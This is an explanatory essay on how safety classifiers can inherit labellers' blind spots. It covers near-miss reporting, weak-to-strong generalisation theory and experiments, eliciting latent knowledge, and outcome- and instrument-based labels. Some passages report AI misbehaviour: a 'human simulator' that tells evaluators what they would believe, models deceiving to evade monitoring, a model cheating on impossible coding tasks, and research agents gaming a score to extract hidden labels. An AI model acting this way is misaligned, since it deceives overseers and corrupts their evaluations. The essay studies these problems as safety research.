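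The people checking the videos were labellers too, and they worked under better conditions than many other labellers. New staff worked at most four hours a day, with a ten-minute break every hour, and a second person reviewed every crash and near-crash. On six tests of detailed coding, the labellers matched the experts' answers 88% of the time on average.

An AI agent's attempt to delete a protected file could serve as a trigger, much like hard braking. A trigger for the drug combination is harder to think of, because the conversation may look normal and the near miss happens later, at the pharmacy.

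### Who has to report near misses by AI systems?

As of November 2025, Wei and Heim found reporting mandates for general-purpose AI in only four jurisdictions: China, the European Union, California and South Korea. None of these appears to require companies to report near misses in general. China requires companies to report illegal content, which could include an answer that harmed nobody, but this duty doesn't cover near misses where the content is legal.

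Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, notes that the European and Californian laws cover only the most serious incidents. The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights, so a near miss doesn't qualify. Most of the incidents that California's SB 53 covers also involve actual harm. One important exception is that, since January 2026, developers of the most advanced models have had to report a model that uses deception to get around their controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. This rule covers one kind of near miss, but not the refused sale at the pharmacy.

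Voluntary databases have a different gap. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, relies on news coverage, and journalists have little reason to write about a poisoning that nearly happened. In 2023, Shrishak proposed that developers and users report AI near misses confidentially and without punishment, as in aviation.

Wei and Heim also favour collecting near misses, but doubt that the aviation model will transfer easily. AI companies compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes depend on labour unions, which barely exist in the AI industry. Harm from a general-purpose model can also occur in almost any profession, so the pharmacist in the example may not know where to send a report. Legal protection would probably encourage more reporting. In one survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said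 they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports.

Self-driving car companies already collect data on near-crashes, but they rarely share it. For *My Precious Crash Data*, Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 employees who worked with such data. The employees saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage, and sharing was politically difficult even within a company. One company's near misses may therefore do little to correct another's blind spots.

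### Training a safety classifier on near misses

No developer seems to have published a chatbot or agent safety classifier trained on near-miss reports, though companies may have trained some privately. Researchers have trained software to sort aviation reports by type of problem, which is different from judging whether a new action is dangerous. Road data is closer to what a classifier would need. *SynSHRP2* (Shi, 2025) describes a synthetic dataset of labelled crashes and near-crashes, based on SHRP 2 and intended partly for developing AI models.

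A classifier would also need examples of ordinary, safe behaviour for comparison. Hankey and colleagues give the example of checking the mirrors, which drivers do so often that it also precedes many crashes. A model trained only on crashes and near-crashes might classify checking the mirrors as dangerous. The SHRP 2 team therefore also labelled 32,586 randomly chosen moments of driving.

A chatbot's ordinary conversations would include near misses that nobody noticed. Suppose the model recommends the drug combination in 100 conversations and people report five of them. If the developer treats the other 95 as safe, they will outweigh the reports in training, like the red-team attacks that a judge failed to recognise. The developer can mostly avoid this by using only a small random sample of ordinary conversations. If the sample is one conversation in 1,000, it will probably contain none of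 the 95, and the five reports will be the only labels the classifier sees for that combination.

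## Can a trained system recognise dangers its labellers could not?

A near-miss report can correct a blind spot because it adds knowledge that the labellers lacked. A capable model may already have that knowledge, for instance from pharmacology in its training data. The labels would then only have to show that danger, out of everything the model can already recognise, is what the developer wants it to report. They would not have to teach the model what is dangerous, so labels with many mistakes might be good enough.

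This is hard to test on real blind spots, because researchers would have to know about dangers that people miss. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which a weak AI model provides the labels in place of a human.

### Measuring the gap

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, set up the standard version of this experiment at OpenAI. They trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. A much larger model, the student, then trained on the small model's labels, mistakes included. For comparison, the researchers trained another copy of the large model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling for how well the student could have done. When the student becomes more accurate than its supervisor, the result is called weak-to-strong generalisation. The usual measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

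PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as if every label had been correct. In one experiment the supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which identified 56.6% of photographs correctly. A newer model trained on AlexNet's labels identified 60.7%, and the same model trained on correct labels identified 63.7%. The PGR is therefore 4.1/7.1, or about 0.58. The newer model had already learned from images without any labels, so AlexNet's labels probably helped it name categories it could already tell apart.

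PGR is an average, so it can be high even when a blind spot remains. Suppose labellers catch 80 of 100 dangerous answers, a student trained on their labels catches 95, and correct labels would have let it catch all 100. The PGR is 0.75, but the five answers the student still misses could be the only five that recommend the drug combination.

Burns and colleagues tested 22 language tasks, chess puzzles and predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. On the language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the gap between that model's performance and its own when trained on correct labels. Strong models recovered almost none of the gap on chess with the weakest supervisors, and usually about a tenth on chatbot answers. Predicting preferences is the closest of these tasks to danger labelling, but its correct labels were themselves human preferences,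 so even recovering the whole gap would only have meant matching people's judgement.

According to the label-noise formula, a flexible model with unlimited data would copy its supervisor exactly, giving a performance gap recovered (PGR) of zero. The student improves on its supervisor only because real training stops short of exact copying. When the gap between the two models was large, students often improved at first and then got worse within the first pass through the training data. Stopping at the best point would have raised the PGR on the language tasks by 15 percentage points, but finding that point requires correct labels.

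Burns and colleagues also tried encouraging the student to trust itself. In this version, the student trains towards a mixture of the supervisor's label and its own current verdict:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's verdict.

When α is 0.75, the highest value the researchers used, and a labeller wrongly marks an answer safe (0), the target depends on the student. If the student leans towards unsafe (1), the target is 0.75, so training strengthens that prediction. If the student also leans towards safe, the target is 0 and the mistake remains. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this method raised the typical PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. It may work less well for danger labels, because the researchers had roughly balanced the two classes and got poor results from confidence methods when one class was much rarer, as unsafe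 answers are in ordinary use.

### Labels with the same accuracy and different mistakes

An appendix to the same paper may be more relevant to blind spots than its main results. Burns and colleagues made several sets of labels that were equally accurate but contained different mistakes. The mistakes fell at random in one set, on the longest texts in another, and on the examples the strong model would have been most confident about in a third. The student's performance varied greatly between sets.

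A more controlled experiment helps explain why. The researchers took a model's internal features for a set of science questions and trained simple classifiers on them. The supervisor classifier could use only some of the features, while the student, which was trained on the supervisor's labels, could use all of them. The student could therefore reproduce all the supervisor's mistakes, and it ended up hardly more accurate than the supervisor. When the researchers replaced these mistakes with the same number of random ones, the student became much more accurate than its labels. They then added random mistakes to the labels of a supervisor that the student could imitate. The student avoided most of the random mistakes but repeated the supervisor's own, so it ended up about as accurate as the supervisor's original labels.

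They also tested the case where copying the supervisor takes no effort, by adding a sentence to each question with the supervisor's answer. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. With the method that encourages the student to trust itself, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046.

The accuracy of a set of danger labels therefore doesn't reliably predict what a student will learn from it. Nobody can predict a tired labeller's slips from the text of an answer, so a student has trouble learning them. A blind spot can be much easier to learn. If labellers accept any calm advice about two common medicines, a student can match their labels by learning to do the same, which is simpler than learning the pharmacology.

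Burns and colleagues found that larger student models copied fewer of their small supervisor models' mistakes than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to copy them. They warned that this might not hold for human supervisors, because language models learn from vast amounts of human writing and may be very good at predicting what a person would think. The students in the experiments had no special experience of imitating small models.

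### When a mistake is hard to copy

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) show in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that a student will correct its supervisor if it cannot fit the supervisor's mistakes without making additional errors elsewhere. This happens when mislabelled examples have many correctly labelled neighbours and the student tends to treat neighbours alike, because agreeing with a wrong label then means disagreeing with the correct labels around it.

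Suppose labellers recognise a dangerous dose of a painkiller when an answer calls it Tylenol, but miss the same dose when the answer calls it acetaminophen, the drug in Tylenol. A model that has learned that these are the same drug will represent the two answers almost identically, so it can't easily pass one and block the other. If most of the answers use the familiar name, the simplest way to fit the labels is to block both, and the model will catch a danger that its labellers missed.

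The deadly drug combination could easily fail the condition. Its nearest neighbours may be other confident answers about taking two medicines together, nearly all of them harmless and correctly labelled safe. The student can then copy the mistaken label without contradicting the labels of its neighbours. The outcome would be different if the student grouped medicines by their effects on the body. If the combination is deadly because both drugs slow breathing, its neighbours might include advice to mix sleeping pills with alcohol, which labellers do mark unsafe. Whether a student can correct a blind spot depends on how it represents the danger, as well as on what the labellers know.

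Hunter Lang and colleagues turn this into a limit on the student's error. Take all the dangerous answers together, and let α be the share that labellers miss, which must be below one half. Let c measure how widely the correctly labelled answers connect to the mislabelled ones. If c is 0.8, any large enough group containing a share s of the correctly labelled answers has neighbours among at least 0.8s of the mislabelled ones. For a student that always treats neighbours alike, and subject to some technical conditions,

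student's error ≤ disagreement with the labels + α(1 − 1.5c).

If labellers miss 20% of dangerous answers and the student disagrees with 20% of their labels on those answers, the student misses at most 16% when c is 0.8. When c is 0.4, the limit rises to 28%, which no longer guarantees that the student does better than the labellers. The theorem covers all dangers together, so it can apply even when labellers miss every example of one kind, but the neighbours that correct the mistake then have to come from other kinds of danger.

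The researchers tested the idea on film reviews. Their supervisor was a crude rule that called a review positive if it used "incredible" more often than "horrible", and negative if the reverse was true. The student used a language model's representation of the whole review. The rule was wrong about 11% of the negative reviews it labelled, and the student was wrong about only 4%. For positive reviews, the rule was wrong about 33% and the student about 35%. The measured value of c was 0.85 for the negative reviews and 0.50 for the positive ones, so the student corrected its supervisor where the theory predicted that it should. (The student's figures come from the worst of five training runs.)

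The rule gave no label to reviews in which neither word was more common. The student was wrong about 16% of the negative reviews in this group and 29% of the positive ones, which is much better than guessing. This suggests that a labeller who can't judge an answer should skip it, because a missing label still lets the student generalise from similar answers, while a wrong "safe" label pushes it away from the right conclusion. But the student can't always generalise to cases without labels. Burns and colleagues trained models on easy chess puzzles with correct solutions, and the models did no better than before, or slightly worse, on the hardest puzzles.

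Theorists have since proposed several other explanations for weak-to-strong generalisation. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists the usual ones: the student has greater capacity, its training discourages complicated solutions, or its training stops before it learns to copy the supervisor's mistakes. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, prove that a student's error can fall with more data at the best possible rate even when its supervisor's error doesn't fall at all. These results are encouraging, but they concern simplified models and average error, and a student with a low average error could still miss every example of a rare danger.

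### Learning to predict the labeller

A student can also fit the labels perfectly by learning what the labeller would say. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what a camera will show after each plan it considers, and people judge from the predicted video whether the diamond is safe. Some plans would let a thief tamper with the camera so that the video shows a diamond that is no longer there. To predict that video correctly, the system must in some sense represent the tampering, and the developers want to train it to report what it represents.

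They could train it on questions that people can answer with confidence. Christiano and colleagues point out that two very different systems would do well in this training. The direct translator puts into words what the system has worked out about the vault. The human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. They agree whenever the person is right. When the video fools the person, the direct translator reports the theft and the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

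If the training data contains even one case where a person was fooled, the human simulator fits the data better, and the same is true of danger labels. Suppose labellers have marked every answer that recommends the drug combination as safe. A classifier that gives these answers a 0.9 probability of being unsafe incurs a penalty of −log 0.1, or 2.3, for each one. A classifier that predicts the labellers' verdicts gives them a probability of 0.01 and incurs a penalty of only 0.01. Training therefore favours the classifier that reproduces the labellers' mistakes.

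Training won't necessarily find the human simulator. Predicting labellers means modelling their knowledge and habits, which could be harder than using a concept of danger that the model already has. Christiano and colleagues leave this question open. They wanted a training method that would work even in the worst case, so the possibility of a human simulator was enough to rule out the simple method. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, from a contest for solutions, discusses detecting a human simulator by checking whether its internal activity helps another model predict human behaviour.

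Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no training method based only on feedback about a system's behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. An honest system and one that simulates its evaluators can give identical answers throughout training and differ only afterwards, on questions that the evaluators would get wrong. The theorem doesn't estimate how often this would happen, and it doesn't rule out methods that examine a model's internals. But a developer who has tested a classifier only on answers that people can judge can't be sure how it will treat answers that they can't.

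*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute, 2026) argues that AI agents trained on human approval to do safety research will make systematic errors that nobody detects, even if the agents are not trying to deceive anyone. The paper focuses on tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding how much a set of safety tests shows about how a model will behave after release. Training removes the errors that reviewers notice, so the remaining ones are concentrated where reviewers are least likely to look. Agents that share the same weights and training data also tend to share the same errors, which makes a second agent's approval less reassuring.

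This is an argument rather than a measurement, and it would be difficult to test directly. Bowkis and colleagues cite current models that misbehave on hard tasks. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks. But developers caught that behaviour, so it can't show how many errors go undetected. In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose a bad judgement. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that safety research can rely on this, because developers might release a dangerous system before they find the error. Errors in danger labels are somewhat more likely to be found when the harm is a single poisoning that somebody reports, though the correction still comes after the harm.

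### Which mistakes does a student inherit?

*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) examines how a student responds when its supervisor relies on a misleading cue. In a standard example, most photographs of cows have grass in the background and most photographs of camels have sand, so a weak model learns to look partly at the background. The cue is wrong for a minority of photographs, such as those of a cow on sand. Danger labels might have a similar problem if most of the unsafe answers that labellers see are rude and most of the safe ones are polite. The minority would then include dangerous advice in a polite tone.

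Liu and colleagues find that the size of this minority matters less than whether its share is the same in the supervisor's training data and in the examples the supervisor labels for the student. If the shares match, a student with enough labels always surpasses its supervisor. If they differ, the student can fail to do so however many labels it gets, and its advantage tends to shrink with the square of the difference, so a difference of 20 percentage points counts four times as much as one of 10. A labelling project could easily create such a difference, for instance by training labellers on red-team answers and then giving them ordinary conversations.

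Their remedy is to train the student a second time, using only the examples on which it is most confident. This consistently improved results on several image datasets with ten pairs of models. It would be risky for a total blind spot, because the student may be most confident about the answers that every labeller wrongly passed. The theory also assumes that both models can represent everything the task requires, so it covers labellers who are misled by a polite tone but not those who have never heard of a drug interaction.

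A more general answer comes from Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, who show that a student inherits the part of its supervisor's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. Their main case is a simple linear model trained on fixed features. Let I be the part of the supervisor's squared error that the student can represent, O the part that it can't, and A the error that the student would make even with correct labels. Then

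supervisor's error = I + O

student's error = A + I.

The student has a lower error than its supervisor when O is greater than A. In one of Li and Cai's examples, supervisors with an average error of 5 lead to a student error of 3 in one case and 6 in another. These figures would result, for instance, if A were 2 in both cases and the supervisors' error split into I = 1 and O = 4 in the first case, and I = 4 and O = 1 in the second.

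A student trained on danger labels that sees only the text can't represent a labeller's tiredness, so it filters out most of the resulting mistakes. But it can inherit mistakes that depend on which medicines an answer mentions, because it can represent those. Greater capability lowers A, because the student makes fewer errors of its own, but it can also raise I, because the student can represent more of what the labellers get wrong. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, but those students trained on limited data and their supervisors were other models.

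Li and Cai also prove a limit on what developers can learn without correct labels. They describe two worlds in which the supervisors give the same labels and training produces the same students, but one of those students is better than its supervisor in the first world and worse in the second. A developer without correct labels can't tell the worlds apart, even with unlimited unlabelled examples. Comparing supervisors doesn't help enough, because their disagreements don't reveal an error they all share. Some correct labels can resolve the uncertainty, and the number needed to choose between supervisors depends more on how many supervisors there are than on how complicated the student is.

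Correct labels from a related task can help identify which of a weak model's labels are right. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict this from the weak model's internal activity. They used correct labels from one set of multiple-choice questions, then applied the network to other sets and kept only the labels it rated most likely to be right. One student model had 8 billion parameters and was trained on labels from a weak model with 0.6 billion. It answered 77.3% of questions correctly before training, 83.8% after training on a random selection of the weak model's labels, 84.9% after training on the labels the network selected, and 85.2% after training on correct labels.

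The network became less reliable when the researchers changed the task format, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. A network that has learned to detect bad labels on familiar dangers might therefore still accept a unanimous "safe" label on an unfamiliar one. The method also uses the supervisor's internal activity, which a developer can't read in human labellers.

### Telling the model who is judging

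Another approach is to assume the model will learn to predict its evaluator and try to make use of that. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026), each training example comes with a description of its evaluator. The model can then learn how the right response changes with the evaluator. After training, the developer describes a better evaluator than any in the data and relies on the model to extrapolate.

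Harris and colleagues tried this with one-digit addition. A user proposed an answer and the model had to say whether it was correct. The reward was faulty on purpose. Correcting a wrong answer earned 1 point, while agreeing with one earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points, depending on the evaluator's suggestibility, which the prompt gave as a percentage. After training, the researchers set it to 0%, a level that had never appeared in training.

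The model then agreed with 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the descriptions. Randomly shuffled descriptions had no effect, so their content mattered. Training worked well in six of nine runs, but in the other three the model remained as likely to agree with wrong answers as before.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained a model on political articles labelled as progressive or conservative. When they later asked it for an "unbiased" article, an automated judge rated 64.8% of the results even-handed, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without the labels. The labels undid only part of the damage from the slanted articles, since the original model had scored 82.0% before training on them.

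A developer could try something similar with danger labels by recording each labeller's background. If the data included labels from crowd workers, nurses and pharmacists, the model might learn how judgements of "unsafe" change with medical knowledge. The developer could then ask it how someone with expertise in every relevant field would label an example. The model would still be a human simulator, but it would be simulating a better-informed human. This has not been tried on blind spots, and describing such an expert can help only if the model knows what that expert would notice. If every label came from crowd workers, the model would also have no examples of how judgements change with expertise. Harris and colleagues present their experiments as small proofs of concept.

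### Recovering 97% of the gap

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the weak-to-strong problem to nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. The supervisor was a model with 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion, and the main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers was better. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after a combined 800 hours of work that cost about $18,000.

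Several of the agents' methods used the student's representations to decide which labels to trust. One, with a PGR of 0.75, kept the half of the examples whose labels best fitted those representations, partly by checking whether similar examples had the same label. This resembles the condition in Hunter Lang and colleagues' theory. Another, with a PGR of 0.93, rewarded the student for giving the same verdict when the two answers swapped places. Both signals could miss a blind spot. Answers about the drug combination may all have the same wrong label, and a student that always prefers the dangerous answer would still give the same verdict after the swap.

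The researchers then tested two of the methods on new tasks without letting the agents redesign them. As Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports, the results were mixed:

| Method | Chatbot answers | Checking maths | Checking code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' best method | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Agents' second method | Not stated in the summary | 0.75 | Worse than the supervisor |

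The second method relied on the student's judgements before training, which were much weaker for code than for maths.

A further test used Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's own training system. The method estimates how likely each of the supervisor's labels is to be right and corrects the doubtful ones. It had reached a PGR of 0.78 in the original experiment, but here it improved the result by only half a percentage point, which could have been chance. The hopeful case depends on the larger model already leaning towards the right answer, and Wen, Qiu and colleagues found that its untrained preferences were too weak to correct the labels, though they had tried only one simple way of measuring those preferences.

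The agents never saw the correct labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a PGR score computed from those labels, so each score gave them some information about the labels. Some agents exploited this by changing a single prediction and checking whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. Others trained with many random starting points and kept whichever scored best. Anthropic disqualified the cheating it detected, and the success on maths suggests that the best method did more than fit the answers to one test. But even without cheating, the search depended on known answers, because the agents used the scores to decide which ideas to pursue.

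A developer with a real blind spot can't compute that score, because measuring both the student's accuracy and the ceiling requires correct labels for the dangers the labellers missed. Scoring against the labellers' own marks, or any test set with the same gap, would reward copying their mistakes. Nine agents searching for the best score would then end up selecting the most accurate human simulator.

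## Which other signals can reveal what labellers miss?

The agents in Anthropic's experiment could measure their progress because the researchers already had the correct answers. A developer with a real blind spot has to get correct labels from somewhere else. Some can come from a pharmacist on the panel or a near-miss report. Developers can also record what happened to people, measure the danger with an instrument, give labellers an AI assistant, or let a model do the labelling.

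### Patients' pain instead of radiologists' grades

Radiologists grade knee arthritis from X-rays, using a scale that researchers developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients in the United States report more pain than other patients with the same grade. Either something outside the knee, such as stress, makes their pain worse, or the grades don't capture something inside the knee.

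Pierson, Cutler and colleagues, whose study appears in slides published by the National Academies, tested this by changing the label. They trained a neural network to predict from each X-ray how much pain the patient reported in that knee, instead of the grade a radiologist would give. They used 25,049 X-rays from 2,877 patients for training and development, and 11,320 X-rays from another 1,295 patients for testing.

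On a 100-point scale, Black patients' pain was 10.6 points worse on average than other patients'. The gap was 9.7 points among patients with the same radiologist's grade and 6.1 points among patients with the same prediction from the network. The grades therefore accounted for 9% of the gap and the network's predictions for 43%.

An X-ray of a knee shows nothing about stress, so if a network can predict the extra pain from the image, at least some of the cause is probably in the knee. The network's predictions also worked within racial groups, which suggests it wasn't just inferring a patient's race from the image and predicting pain from that. The grades and other features that radiologists commonly measure explained only 73% of the variation in its predictions, so it was evidently also using something else in the images, which the researchers could not identify.

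Changing the label accounted for only part of the improvement. The network also learned more about what the grades missed when its training data included the people affected. When the researchers removed all Black patients from the training data, the network still explained 2.3 times as much of the gap as the grades did. With equally large training sets that included Black patients, it explained 4.9 times as much.

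This is good evidence that a trained system can recognise something its usual labellers overlook, provided the training signal comes from elsewhere. But pain is a noisy label. The network explained only 16% of the variation in patients' pain, compared with 10% for the grades. A network trained on pain would also tend to overlook damage that doesn't hurt.

Outcome labels can be hard to get, too. According to the National Academies slides, every hospital has X-rays with radiologists' readings, but X-rays paired with patients' pain are much harder to find. A chatbot developer would have to learn what users did after a conversation and what happened to them, then work out whether the advice was the cause.

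### Harm that is rare or comes too late

The researchers could learn from pain because it was common. Patients reported severe pain in 38% of the knees in the test set. A developer can't collect thousands of catastrophes, and a record without any is weaker evidence than it looks. If each use of a system has a probability p of causing a disaster, the probability of n uses without one is

(1 − p)ⁿ,

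which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. To be 95% confident that disasters happen less than once in a million uses, a developer needs about three million uses without one. Even then, the conclusion holds only while the system and its users stay the same.

A filter also prevents the outcomes that developers could use to correct it. If it blocks an answer, nobody acts on that answer, so the developer never finds out whether it would have done harm.

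Harm may also become visible only well after the last chance to prevent it. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, give the example of a robot arm lifting an open bag of sweets. If the arm pulls too fast, a spill becomes unavoidable before any sweets have fallen. A labeller judging by what is visible would mark that moment as safe.

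Their method works backwards from the visible failures. Let ℓ(s) be a classifier's score for situation s, negative if the failure has already happened. Let s′ be the situation that follows if the robot takes action a. The safety value of s is

V(s) = min{ℓ(s), max over a of V(s′)}.

A negative value means that failure has happened or that no available action can prevent it. The robot predicts s′ with a world model, a network that has learned how actions change the robot's sensor readings. The robot can then switch to a safer action while one still exists. In simulation, this reduced safety failures by 63.6% compared with an unfiltered policy trained by imitation.

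The method needs examples of failure and a world model that accurately predicts how actions lead to failure. Researchers can repeatedly spill sweets to collect labels, but they can't stage real catastrophes. Nakamura and colleagues note that any assurance applies only within the robot's learned representation of the world.

### An infrared camera as the labeller

An instrument can supply a label before anyone is hurt. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to keep the wax from overheating. People can't reliably judge its temperature by looking, so the researchers used an infrared camera. Software labelled a moment unsafe whenever the wax's brightness in the infrared image exceeded a set level, which corresponded to an average of about 72°C.

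The researchers trained two safety filters with these labels, one using only ordinary video and the other using video and infrared. The robot's normal controller kept the pan on the hotplate, and the filter was supposed to take over and lift it in time. The filter with infrared lifted the pan in all 20 trials. In 85% of trials, the video-only filter failed to lift the pan and prevent burns.

Both filters learned from infrared labels, so the video-only filter failed because of its limited input, not because a labeller had missed the danger. Safe wax and overheated wax can look much the same on video, so the filter couldn't reliably match the footage to the labels. The knee study had the opposite problem, since the X-rays contained information that the radiologists' grades left out.

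A chatbot developer needs to know whether a danger can be detected from the answer alone. If an answer names two medicines that are deadly together, a pharmacist's labels can teach a classifier to detect the danger. If the answer names only one and the user already takes the other, even perfect labels can't help a classifier that is given only the answer. The classifier needs access to the user's medical history, or the chatbot needs to ask what else the user takes.

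### Testing whether the information is there

Kim and colleagues measured how much each camera revealed about the danger. Let Y be the correct label and X what the model sees. The mutual information between them is

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before observing X. It equals the average −log p penalty for a predictor that uses only the overall frequency of unsafe moments. H(Y | X) is the average penalty for the best possible predictor that also uses X. Dividing I(Y; X) by H(Y) gives the share of the uncertainty that observing X removes, from 0 if X gives no information about the label to 1 if X determines the label.

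Nobody can build the best possible predictor, so the researchers trained a simple classifier on each model's internal encoding of the images and used its penalty instead. This gives an estimate of the minimum share, because a better classifier might extract more:

| What the model sees | Share of uncertainty removed | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.221 | 87.0% | 62.6% |
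| Infrared | 0.801 | 96.9% | 98.3% |
| Both | 0.853 | 97.9% | 98.8% |

When most moments are safe, a classifier can be highly accurate while missing most of the dangerous ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy might have accepted the video-only model. Balanced accuracy, which gives safe and unsafe moments equal weight, reveals some of this weakness, and the mutual-information estimate shows the clearest difference between the two cameras. The estimates are rough because the researchers had 40 recordings of the wax task for this test and kept only a tenth of them for evaluation.

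The test could also work for text, but it needs correct labels. If the labellers have a blind spot, a model can score highly by predicting their mistakes.

### Infrared in training only

Kim and colleagues also trained a world model that received only video but had to predict both the video and the infrared images. The robot could then work without an infrared camera. With this model's filter, the robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials, as it did with the filter that had infrared throughout.

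Training with infrared did not enable the robot to tell temperature from video. The share of uncertainty removed was 0.15, no better than for the model trained on video alone. It did improve predictions of an action's outcome. For predictions 16 steps ahead, the F1 score was 0.943, compared with 0.899 for the video-only model and 0.986 for the model given both video and infrared. The robot had apparently learned that lifting the pan reduces the danger, even though it couldn't tell how close the wax was to overheating.

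As a result, the filter learned how to intervene but not when. It usually acted earlier than the filter with infrared, and at much more variable temperatures. The experiment didn't penalise this, so a robot that always lifted the pan immediately would also have had a perfect lift rate, even though it would be less useful to a cook.

In the researchers' other task, a robot tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. Video showed spills clearly once they had happened, removing 96% of the uncertainty about whether there was a spill at a given moment. But it couldn't show whether the bottle was full. In 50 trials, a model using only video put the probability of a spill below 0.2 just before more than half of the spills. A model that also used a touch sensor on the robot's finger made this mistake only once.

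The researchers then made the robots more cautious by setting each model's alarm threshold from recorded spills, aiming to let through about 12% of them. Both robots spilled rice in 14% of trials with a full bottle. When the bottle was empty and pouring was harmless, the robot with the touch sensor went ahead 60% of the time, compared with 18% for the video-only robot.

Instruments have blind spots too. The infrared label was based on the average brightness of the wax, so it could miss a small hot spot and would not detect fumes. For chatbots, the nearest equivalent may be a database of drug interactions. Software could use it to label any answer that recommends a listed combination as unsafe, even if every labeller thought the answer was safe. It would miss unlisted interactions and answers that describe a medicine without naming it.

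### Labellers with a critic

An AI assistant can point out a danger and leave the decision to the labeller. William Saunders, who had led the Atari experiments, later worked on this at OpenAI. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), labellers looked for flaws in summaries of stories and articles. Some also saw up to eight criticisms from a language model, which they could accept, edit or ignore. These labellers found about 50% more flaws and took only slightly longer.

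The labellers might have accepted bad criticisms, so the researchers also had people write summaries with a deliberately subtle flaw. Labellers found the planted flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time with it. The people who wrote the misleading summaries considered 73% of the criticisms labellers made without help valid, and 71% of those made with it.

The number of valid criticisms per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96. Because the valid share stayed about the same, the number of invalid criticisms must have risen too, from roughly 0.2 to 0.4 per summary. That increase is acceptable if somebody checks each criticism, but it could be a serious problem if every criticism becomes an "unsafe" label.

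The models were also better at judging whether a summary was flawed than at explaining the flaw in a written criticism, and larger models showed no clear sign of closing this gap. A critic might therefore rate the deadly drug combination as suspicious but fail to mention the interaction. Developers could show labellers the critic's overall score as well as its comments, although a score doesn't include an explanation that labellers can check.

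OpenAI's next critic, CriticGPT, reviewed code. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one. The contractors then rated criticisms of the code, and the researchers trained CriticGPT on these ratings. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's criticisms to human ones 63% of the time on naturally occurring bugs.

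The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each example. They still wrote fewer comments than the critic and sometimes lacked knowledge of a particular software library. A critic that supplies missing knowledge could help with blind spots as well as lapses of attention.

McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a labeller had rated "flawless". Most of this data was not code. When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the criticism. In 24% of these cases, they found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without criticisms, the figure was 6%. Part of this difference comes from the critic selecting which answers people reviewed, but this selection is also useful because it directs limited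 human time to the most likely mistakes.

CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial complaints more often than people did. Its longer lists of criticisms included more real bugs but also more false ones. People who edited CriticGPT's comments caught about as many bugs as it did alone, with fewer false alarms. McAleese and colleagues warn that critic models could remove some human biases and introduce new, consistent ones. If a critic wrongly objects to every careful warning about overdoses and labellers usually agree, a classifier trained on their labels will learn to block those warnings.

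### What should the assistant show?

Later experiments suggest that people should see an assistant's evidence but not its verdict. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied fact-checking at Google DeepMind, using 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker with a search engine judged about 87.7% of them correctly, compared with about 80.6% for the majority vote of human raters.

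The AI was much less reliable when its confidence was low. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. Sending only these sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Also showing people the AI's search results and selected quotations raised it to 91.3%. The researchers chose the confidence threshold on the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, so the gains may be slightly smaller on new sentences.

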